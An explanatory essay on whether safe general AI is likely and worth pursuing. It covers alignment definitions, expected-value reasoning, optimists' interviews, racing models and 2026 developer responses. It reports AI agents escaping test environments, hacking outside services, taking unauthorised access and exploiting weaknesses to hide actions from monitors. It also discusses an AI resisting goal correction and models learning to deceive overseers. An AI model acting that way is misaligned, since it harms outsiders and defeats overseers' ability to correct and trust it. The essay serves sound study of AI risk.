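# Is Safe General AI Likely to Succeed, and Is It Worth Pursuing if the Chance Is Very Small?

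## What counts as success, and the two questions asked about it

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Since about 2000, a growing number of researchers have asked whether such systems would be safe.

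People ask two questions about safe general AI: how likely the world is to end up with it, and whether it makes sense for a person or a donor to work towards it, particularly if the chance of success is something like one in ten thousand or one in a million. They often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. Different writers also use "success" for quite different outcomes, which adds to the confusion.

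### Friendly AI, alignment, and why capability is not enough

The older name for general AI that reliably acts for humanity's good is Friendly AI, a term coined by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses it for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour and doesn't specify how the system works internally. But Yudkowsky required that the safety not depend on the system having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard might work well for a while but would then fail completely.

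Most researchers now speak of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers, or humanity, intend. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) gave a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared the AI to a human assistant who buys apples because she believes her employer likes them. She is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. She could also misread an instruction or miss a bad side effect and still be aligned. Teaching her more about the world or her employer would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because alignment in this sense concerns motives.

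Christiano also separated alignment from the older "control problem", which is how to cope with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's. One answer to that problem would be to lock the AI in a very secure box. Alignment is the attempt to avoid the difference in preferences altogether.

Friendly AI and alignment therefore mean slightly different things. Yudkowsky had the good of humanity in mind, but an AI that is aligned in Christiano's sense could have any operator, including someone with terrible plans.

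A very capable AI might well work out what people want, but it might not act on that knowledge. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that appeared on the website KurzweilAI.net, illustrates this with an AI in a car factory whose one ultimate goal is to paint cars green. The management decides that it would rather have red cars, and the programmers set about changing the goal. The AI can predict that its future self will then paint cars red and that fewer cars will be green. That outcome is bad by its current goal, so it tries to stop the programmers, though it bears them no malice. If anything, a more capable AI would foresee the correction sooner and resist it better.

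The article's remedy was to build the AI to treat its goals as uncertain, as a best guess at what the programmers meant. The AI would then take a correction as better information about its goal and have no reason to resist it. The article estimated that this would take relatively little extra effort compared with building a working goal system in the first place, which is strikingly hopeful. It also observed that more computing power makes AI easier to create but doesn't make Friendly AI easier, so delaying the safety work puts it at a greater disadvantage.

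A further difficulty is that a system trained by optimisation may end up pursuing something other than its training target. Christiano points out that evolution optimised people for reproductive fitness, yet they do not aim to maximise it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell reached a similar diagnosis in his book *Human Compatible*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises him as arguing that the central challenge of advanced AI is matching machine objectives to human values, and that intelligence itself is not the problem.

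These examples are good evidence that a system can be competent without being safe, but poor evidence of how often this will happen in systems that people actually build. The car painter has an absolute goal because its inventor gave it one, and evolution is a single, loose analogy. Only experiments and experience can settle how often competent systems will be unsafe in practice.

### Three meanings of success

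The least demanding definition of success is that AI causes no existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defines such a catastrophe similarly, as a near-total loss of value this century. A person's "P(doom)" is the probability they give to such a catastrophe from AI. On most accounts, one could occur without anyone dying, for example if AI systems governed forever and people had no say. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can also lose control of their affairs through sufficient disruption alone, without an AI seizing power.

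If success means avoiding catastrophe, a world that never builds general AI also counts as a success. One minus P(doom) may therefore be larger than the chance of getting safe general AI, because it includes worlds that ban the technology or never manage to build it.

A second definition of success is that the AI does what its operators intend. This is stricter than Christiano's definition of alignment in one respect, because the AI has to succeed at what they intend as well as try. It also applies to only one system at a time, so a company could meet it fully with its own AI while a competitor's AI is out of control.

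The most demanding definition of success is that AI makes the long-run future go well. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by Friendly AI, and it is by far the hardest to specify because people disagree about what a good future would contain.

An invented case shows how much the three definitions can differ. Suppose that a shipping company builds the first general AI. Its directors, who are decent and cautious, instruct it to end hunger and disease and then keep society exactly as it is. The AI understands the instructions perfectly and carries them out. Nobody starves or goes to war, and for the next million years people lead fairly pleasant lives in a world frozen at the customs and knowledge of the founding year, with its prisons and slaughterhouses still running. The project succeeded by the definition based on operators' intentions, because the AI did what its operators intended. Most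 people would probably say that it avoided catastrophe too, although anyone who reads "loss of humanity's prospects" broadly could object that nobody can undo the freeze. The project failed to make the long-run future go well, because the freeze ruled out nearly everything better that people might have done with those million years.

The verdicts change if one detail is different. Suppose the AI cures the diseases but ignores the order to freeze society, and people remain free to improve it and do. The future goes well and there is no catastrophe, but the operators did not get what they asked for. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he imagined a "truly perfect" Friendly AI, which would take the friendly action even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Or suppose the directors are not decent, and they ask for a weapon, get exactly what they asked for, and kill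 everyone with it. In that case the AI obeyed perfectly, and the outcome was as bad as it could be.

The probability of success can depend heavily on how success is defined, even if a person's beliefs stay the same. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses an example in which humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future, if humanity survives, is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. He says these figures are close to his own views. Survival here means avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment from any source, so the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe in particular must be at least as high.

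The 10% is the average value of surviving futures, not the probability of a good one, so estimating that probability requires a threshold. Suppose a future counts as good if it is at least half as good as the best. Take the figures as exactly 80% and 10%, and assume that no surviving future is worse than nothing. Then the chance of a good future, given survival, is at most 20%, because a 20% chance of a future half as good as the best already accounts for the entire 10% average. Multiplying by the 80% chance of survival gives an overall chance of at most 16%. The same person, with the same beliefs, could therefore put the chance of success at "at least 80%" if success means survival, or "at most 16%" if it means a good future.

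### The world's chance and one project's chance

Whichever definition one picks, there are two probabilities to estimate. The baseline chance is the probability that the world as a whole ends up with safe general AI. The marginal chance is the amount by which one person, project or sum of money raises the baseline chance:

marginal chance = P(success with the project) − P(success without the project)

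Expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, shows the reason for separating the two questions. A student with a 600-euro bicycle and a 5% chance of having it stolen this year has an expected loss of 30 euros (5% of 600). A better lock that halves the risk to 2.5% would reduce her expected loss to 15 euros, saving her 15 euros on average. Leaving aside the nuisance of a theft, she should buy the lock if it costs 10 euros but not if it costs 20.

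Her baseline chance of keeping the bicycle was 95%, and the lock adds 2.5 percentage points. To find out what the lock is worth, she multiplies the 2.5 points by 600 euros. She can use the 95% to judge how worried to be, but she can't decide whether to buy anything from that figure alone.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because people say "one in a million" without specifying which chance they mean. Somebody who gives the world a one-in-a-million baseline chance thinks that humanity is almost certainly finished, or at least will almost certainly never have safe general AI. But a donor who thinks her own donation adds one in a million may believe the world has an excellent chance, and may just be realistic about how much one donation does. A tiny baseline chance limits the marginal chance, because if the world has one chance in a million with everybody's work included, no single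 project can have added more than that. If the baseline chance is 50%, a project may add a great deal or nothing, and a badly chosen one can have a negative marginal chance, meaning that it makes success less likely.

Expected value also shows why the definition of success affects what is worth working on. Forethought approximates the expected value of the future as humanity's chance of surviving multiplied by how good the future is expected to be if it does. With MacAskill's illustrative figures, that is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 1 × 0.1, or 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1, or 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. If survival is 95% likely and the expected quality is 5%, the second gain is 361 times the first.

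Those ratios compare complete solutions, but a donor can fund only a little progress on one problem or the other. The donor therefore has to consider how much a contribution would help, as well as the size of the problem. MacAskill regards doubt about how far anyone can improve the quality of the future as the strongest argument against his view, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar priority.

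Expected value is known to give implausible advice when a very small probability is attached to a very large reward. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that handing it over has the higher expected value, even if the chance that he is honest is tiny. Most people feel sure that they should keep the wallet, and critics of AI safety work suspect that the case for it is the same kind of argument as the stranger's.

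A disaster can be very likely even if the chance that your money averts it is vanishingly small. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) points out that some defenders of AI safety work confuse these two chances when they reply that the danger from AI is not improbable. Whether you are in the position of the mugger's victim depends on the chance of averting the disaster. Whether the marginal chance for AI safety work really is that small needs a separate estimate.

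### How the question spread

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, originally to speed AI up. He grew worried about where AI might lead, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on the risks, which scientists in the field largely ignored at the time. In 2010 and again in 2013, people publicly disputed whether the institute was likely to make a difference. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) recounts how researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, sought out people in 2019 who were relatively optimistic. One of them, Rohin Shah, gave a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention, according to *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. MIRI, by contrast, had concluded by 2024 that human extinction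 was the default result of further AI development, and had turned towards policy and public communication. By then, the companies building the most capable systems employed their own alignment researchers, and governments had also taken up the subject. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to the advisory panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts reviewed the evidence. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommended research on, among other things, methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

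## The argument that AI researchers will want to make their systems safe

The simplest reason to give the world a high baseline chance is that the people who build AI have to live with the results. An AI that kills everyone also kills its makers and their children, so they have an excellent reason to prevent it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody wants to build an AI that kills them.
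2. Dangerous faults will appear in mild, survivable forms before they appear in fatal ones.
3. Researchers who see such faults will work on the causes.
4. The researchers can solve the problems in the time available.

If all four are true, the world will probably avoid an existential catastrophe from AI, which is the least demanding kind of success, even without a special effort by people who worry about the distant future.

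The second premise matters most. Almost everyone wants to survive, but that doesn't help people who don't know they are in danger, and nobody can fix a fault that first appears when it kills them. Researchers call a visible, survivable failure a warning sign. The number of warning signs will depend on takeoff, the passage of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff could be gradual, with visible intermediate stages, or discontinuous, happening in a sudden jump.

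### Four interviews with optimists

The classic statement of this argument comes from interviews that AI Impacts held in 2019 with Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Shah summarised all four in a 2020 newsletter and found that the interviewees mostly agreed that the traditional arguments for danger were weak and that sudden jumps in AI progress were unlikely. They also mostly expected the problem to become easier once people knew more about powerful AI, and expected ordinary AI researchers to try to fix it once there was evidence of it.

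In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a 90% chance of safety, a number he called extremely rough. It covered only disasters in which an AI works against people in pursuit of goals they don't share. He couldn't easily imagine such an AI causing extinction without deceiving anybody, and he would have been very surprised if no weaker system had first tried the same thing and been caught. His estimate excluded a slower route to disaster, in which AI systems come to run the whole economy and people gradually lose their influence.

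The argument depends heavily on takeoff being gradual, by which Shah meant free of jumps, not necessarily slow. If AI went from below human level to ten thousand times human level in a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, though he trusted that figure even less than his overall estimate of 10%. Together, the two figures imply that he thought such a jump unlikely, since a one-in-seven chance of a jump, multiplied by 70%, would already account for the full 10%. Someone who thinks a jump is as likely as not, and who accepts Shah's 70%, should put the risk at 35% or more.

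Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, estimated that AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut the loss to 5%. Before considering AI specifically, he started from a low estimate because, he reasoned, there can't be many things that each destroy a tenth of the future's value. Fifty of them would leave only about half a percent of it.

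Readers of Shah's newsletter objected that this argument is about where the value is and doesn't show what is probable. Suppose that half of all possible worlds face a hundred such threats and half face none. The worlds without threats then hold about 38,000 times as much expected value as the others, but your chance of living in one is still 50%. One reader compared this to falling off a 90-storey building, where most of your expected utility lies in the cases where somebody has put up a net, but that doesn't make a net likely. I think these readers are right that the prior isn't evidence of safety, although it may still be a good guide to which worlds to plan for.

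Christiano's other argument doesn't depend on the prior. The case for doom, as he saw it, is that people can't tell an AI that is trying to do the right thing from one that is behaving well until it can safely stop, and that they have no crisp definition of "the right thing" to select for. But AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists several "saving throws" (in role-playing games, last dice rolls that let a character escape harm), any one of which would be enough. There may turn out to be no problem, people may be able to cope with the problem through a little effort, or they may agree not to build the dangerous kind of AI.

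Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three ways out has a 50% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. If they tend to fail in the same circumstances, that chance is higher, up to 50%. Some overlap seems likely, since a sudden jump in ability would leave little time for either a modest fix or an agreement. The number of ways out therefore matters less than whether one event could make them all fail.

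In *Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave*, Gleave, an AI researcher, gave about a 10% chance that making AI safe is as hard as in a caricature of MIRI's view, where every design is unsafe unless it rests on mathematical principles. He gave a 20 to 30% chance that safety will almost certainly be solved by default. The remaining 60 to 70% covers the cases in between, where extra work is most likely to matter.

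The economist Robin Hanson was the most sceptical about doing the work early. He expected AI to progress in small steps over something like centuries, and he thought it worth having perhaps a hundred people pay attention to safety in the meantime. He argued that effort achieves much more once there is a concrete design to work on, and that thousands of enthusiasts predicting doom would only teach the public to ignore later warnings. In January 2025 the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that he expected AI to reach the technical level of general AI within two to four years, through systems that are largely scaled-up versions of current ones. If Barak is right, researchers already have concrete designs to work on, and Hanson's argument about them now favours doing more safety work.

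AI Impacts went looking for optimists, so the four interviews show how the optimistic case runs and not how many researchers accept it.

### Where Shah and Christiano stand now

Shah now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In an interview published in 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, he still expected people to avoid catastrophic misalignment, and to see many of the problems in advance and deal with them. He has read the main arguments that disaster is likely and thinks they show at most that it is plausible, which he considers reason enough to work on preventing it. The good behaviour of current AI models doesn't reassure him much, because he worries about overseeing systems whose reasoning people can no longer follow, and those don't exist yet.

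Shah also made a concession that bears directly on the second premise. Safety techniques that work while AI systems are too weak to take over have to keep working once the systems are strong enough. An AI that knew when it would become strong enough could behave impeccably until then. Shah thinks researchers can still make progress beforehand on the underlying difficulties, such as oversight. He was less guarded in 2019, when he could hardly imagine an AI turning on people without some earlier attempt to deceive them.

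Christiano's later estimates are more pessimistic. In a 2023 post, *My views on “doom”*, he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future, by whatever means, within ten years of building powerful AI. Neither is quite comparable to his earlier 10% figure, which was a loss of expected value.

### Will researchers repair the fault or hide it?

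Shah thinks his main disagreement with the pessimists is probably about whether researchers, if the warning signs come, will solve the problem or apply a patch that fails on the next, stronger system. He said he didn't know why people's intuitions about this differ.

Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells a story of how patching could go wrong. Companies sell customer-service AIs that sometimes invent facts or insult people. The companies train them against this, complaints fall, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety. Years later, much stronger AI systems fake research data and steal money from bank accounts. The companies respond with the same kind of training and the incidents become rare again, but this time the training has taught the systems to avoid getting caught. Incidents would also have become rare if the systems had become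 honest, so the companies can't tell from the drop which has happened.

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* explicitly describes what might happen and does not argue that it will. Still, premise three requires researchers to be able to tell a repaired fault from a hidden one, and good intentions don't give them that ability.

Shah has two replies. In 2019 he said that when people noticed AI systems treating some groups unfairly, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. On this view, developers tolerate imperfect fixes when little is at stake, but would not if their own lives were at risk. In 2026 he added that developers reward AI systems for results over perhaps a week or a month, and that nobody is going to run training episodes that last a year. He said this naturally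 produces a system that grabs any chance of a high score within the week, which is very different from one that plans for years to take over the world. He accepts that short-term cheating might generalise into long-term scheming, but he doesn't expect this by default.

I think the reply about fairness is the weaker one. It shows that researchers work on a problem once they can see and measure it, but Karnofsky's worry is about a problem that stops showing up in measurements. The reply about training addresses that worry, but it holds only as long as developers keep the episodes short. How developers responded when faults appeared in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence than anyone's intuition from 2019.

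### Motives, beliefs and other people's risks

The first premise, that nobody wants to build an AI that kills them, seems clearly true, but someone may still build one in the mistaken belief that it is safe. *People will try to make ASI*, a dialogue about artificial superintelligence, argues that developers have strong motives to believe their AI is safe, because their income, their prestige and the pleasure of the work all depend on it. It also predicts that people will get used to each new ability, and that companies and governments will treat signs of danger as a reason to hurry, so that the wrong people don't build ASI first.

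The dialogue supports its pessimism with historical cases, including pandemics, climate change and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. The officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge whether a report of American missiles was real, and he correctly decided it was not. Sunlight on clouds had caused the report. This selection is rather one-sided because it omits successes like the international agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. Christiano thought it was too early to draw conclusions from people's lack of concern. Bergal (2019) reports that he saw no good evidence yet for confident pessimism and thought people who were unworried then might well become worried as human-level AI approached. Some of that has since happened. Shah recalls that when Google DeepMind surveyed its researchers about what had changed their minds on safety, all but about one named an advance in AI capabilities,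 such as the release of GPT-4.

A factory that pollutes a river keeps the profit while its neighbours get the dirty water. Shah thinks AI is different, because extinction would be just as bad for the developers as for everyone else. But the developers would still get more of the gains. Imagine a founder who would accept a 2% chance of dying in return for enormous wealth and a place in history. Plenty of people take risks like that with their own lives, but this founder also imposes the risk on eight billion others, most of whom gain much less. His fear of death will make him only as careful as he would be for himself. The developers might even benefit from catastrophes that kill no one, such as most people permanently losing their say in what happens.

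One careless developer could also be enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten companies can build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 95% chance of handling it properly, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Barak disputes that one failure would be enough, arguing that the damage an unaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Similarly, he argues, if most computing power runs AI systems that follow instructions, those systems can contain the few that are not obedient. He admits that attackers may gain more from intelligence than defenders do, which would raise the share of well-behaved AI that the world needs. His argument also depends on several developers reaching superintelligence at around the same time. He agrees that humanity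 would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it was bent on destroying us.

### Whether there is enough time

The first of Barak's six claims is that safety will not take care of itself. He grants that the market will push in the right direction, because customers will not trust an unsafe AI with important work, but he objects that this may be too slow. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the industry took fifty years to cut the death rate per kilometre travelled by a factor of about a hundred, even though everybody wanted safe flights from the start. AI may go "from bicycles (GPT-2) to spaceships (AGI) in a decade", and AI safety has no single outcome to measure like a safe landing.

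People can keep using a method long after its flaws are known. In 1996, cryptographers already knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems were still using MD5 in 2020, even though their owners wanted them to be secure.

Christiano replied in 2019 that people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove that they can't, so early failure is weak evidence of how hard alignment is. He added that a proof of impossibility would help, because it would give everyone a reason not to build the AI. Shah agreed with the general rule but doubted that it applies to alignment, because nobody has a formal statement of the problem that doesn't rely on intuitive ideas like "trying to do something". Alignment may therefore be one of the messy problems that take longer.

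By 2026 Shah had a different reply. He argued that if AI systems speed up research on making AI more capable, they should speed up safety research by about as much, because the two kinds of work are very similar, so developers needn't solve everything now. *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* quotes him as saying that his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. Barak also expects AI to help a lot, but he doubts there will be a convenient interval between the arrival of an expert AI researcher and the widespread use of AI in dangerous settings. He also thinks safety is largely infrastructure, which someone has to build before there are brilliant ideas to run on it. Shah says companies must be willing to spend computing power on safety for his argument to hold, and he advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic. He says they do care, but a new model has to satisfy perhaps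 a hundred requirements at once, and they can manage only a few safety improvements at a time.

### Is racing a bad trade?

Competition could undermine the argument even if every developer is sane and well informed. In 2019, Shah was less worried about this than most of his colleagues. He called racing a bad trade for each developer, because it gains them a little more control over the future but adds a little to the risk of extinction. He concluded that in equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing course alone, everyone is cautious. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a country needs to be able to threaten its enemy with nuclear weapons, but nobody needs to be able to threaten an AI catastrophe that would hit them as well.

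Numbers show when he is right. Two firms have equal chances of building the first general AI. By cutting corners, one of them can raise its chance from 50% to 60%, at the price of a 5% risk that everyone dies. It values its own victory at 1, extinction at 0 and its rival's victory at v. Its expected value is then:

without racing: 0.5 + 0.5v

with racing: 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4v) = 0.57 + 0.38v

Racing is better for a firm only if 0.07 is greater than 0.12v, so v must be below about 0.58. A firm that thinks its rival would do nearly as well, with v at 0.9, would do worse by racing (0.91 against 0.95). A firm that thinks its rival would use the AI badly, with v at 0.3, would do better by racing (0.68 against 0.65).

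If v is 0.3 for both firms, both will race. If each adds its own 5% risk, their chances of winning return to 50% each and the world has about a 10% chance of extinction. Each firm's expected value falls to 0.59, below the 0.65 it would have if neither raced. But neither gains by stopping alone, since its expected value would then fall to 0.55. The public, if it doesn't care which firm wins, takes on the 10% risk and gains nothing.

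The firm's beliefs about the danger matter as much as its values. If it thinks that racing adds a 1% risk instead of 5%, it will race whenever v is below about 0.90, so an honest mistake about the danger can lead a fairly tolerant firm to race. Shah named much the same exceptions, saying he would worry more if the danger were real and some developers didn't believe in it, or if racing a little harder could give a developer a decisive advantage over everyone else.

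Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already studied a more general version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity between them. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

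If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, every team in equilibrium chooses the same level of safety:

safety = maximum capability ÷ (number of teams × enmity), up to a limit of 1

With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and full enmity, the formula gives a safety level of 1 and no risk of disaster. With four teams it gives 0.5, so the risk is 50%. Each team is less careful when there are more teams, because its caution matters only if it wins, and with more rivals it probably won't. Halving the enmity among the four teams brings the risk back to zero. A higher maximum capability also makes the race safer, because skill matters more and a team gains less by neglecting safety.

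The paper's most surprising finding is that information can make the race more dangerous. For the same two hostile teams, with a maximum capability of 2, the risk is zero when they know nothing, about 33% when each knows its own capability, and about 42% when each knows both. When both capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead divided by the enmity, because if it were any more careful, the other team would gain by taking fewer precautions to overtake it. Two teams that know they are almost equally capable therefore take almost no precautions. Moving from private to public knowledge can also lower the risk, as it does from about 78% to 67% when the enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5.

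The model assumes that there is a finish line and that whoever crosses it first settles the future. Shah doubts this. He expects capabilities to keep improving on all sides, with the balance of power shifting continuously and no moment when anyone can say they have won. If he is right, there is less to gain from cutting corners than the model assumes. But that again depends on takeoff being gradual. If capabilities jumped suddenly, the first team might win everything, and it would have had no warning signs to learn from.

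## What AI developers have done when problems appeared

The optimistic argument predicts that dangerous faults will appear in survivable forms before fatal ones, and that developers who see them will fix the causes. In 2019 there was little evidence to test either prediction. Since then, AI agents have attacked real companies, and the agents' developers have had to decide, largely in public, how to respond.

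### The warnings came with damage

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access during tests in which they accidentally had internet access. In September, an OpenAI research model obtained limited, unauthorised internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement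 with four firms*.

The evidence so far therefore supports the first prediction. AI agents harmed outsiders in ways their developers had not intended, people noticed, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. But a record like this can never include a fault that killed everyone without warning, because no one would be left to compile it. The incidents show that some dangerous faults appear early, but not whether the worst ones will.

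People can also misread a warning when it comes. According to OpenAI's account of July, the agents' activity had caused an outage in an internal system by 4 July. The company opened a security incident the next day, its security team fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face came afterwards. The fixes had left the agents still inclined to do the kind of thing that had caused the outage. Outages are common in large computer systems, though, and this one is much easier to recognise as a warning now than it was then.

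### What the developers stopped, and for how long

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The reasons were the attack and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

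After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An optimist may see this as the most encouraging event of the year, since OpenAI found the fault before the public got the model. But shelving a release leaves the model inside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also internal.

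Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Axios added that neither company was stopping.

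Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. No incident prompted the delay, which was meant mainly to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. This gives some support to Shah's view that racing is a bad trade, because a company convinced that the first to finish wins everything would be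 reluctant to give up so much of its lead.

A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk for investors in its October prospectus. New products still came out in September and November, and the shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. The critic still believes that a delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic decides how long the delay lasts.

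### Containment, monitoring and motives

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. By November it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a newer central system, Control Room, that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the frontier research models also stop.

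OpenAI credits a monitor with detecting the September incident. If so, the kind of monitoring that the company extended after one failure caught the next one while it was still small, which is good evidence that the company learned from the first.

Later checks had more mixed results. Before it resumed training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them escape to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed them. It reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.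 OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Most of these repairs limit what a misbehaving model can reach, or how long it can go unnoticed. They would be worth having even if nobody ever solved alignment, but they don't change what the model is trying to do. OpenAI says it is also working on that by improving its training rewards so that they discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably, training models to be more honest, and training them not to exploit gaps in oversight. Karnofsky's difficulty applies to this last kind of training, since a drop in incidents wouldn't show whether the models had become honest or had only got better at avoiding detection.

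### Promises made and dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company argued, as quoted by Futurism, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

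The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F, according to the institute's summary. The reviewers doubted the main research methods for examining a model's internal workings because "detection is not prevention". Several reviewers campaign on AI risk, so they are probably stricter than a randomly chosen panel would be. Four companies also didn't answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and a company that discloses little may do more than its grade suggests. Neither point explains much of why the highest grade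 for existential safety was a D+.

The index uses evidence only up to 3 June, so it doesn't cover the summer's pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their promises to pause, then paused anyway within months. This doesn't show that the promises were unimportant, because the pauses lasted only weeks and a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. Nobody yet knows whether either company would stop for a year while a competitor pulled ahead.

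Meanwhile, the companies made new promises. Axios reported in August that the frontier companies had joined in signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety. Anthropic committed to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says his company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

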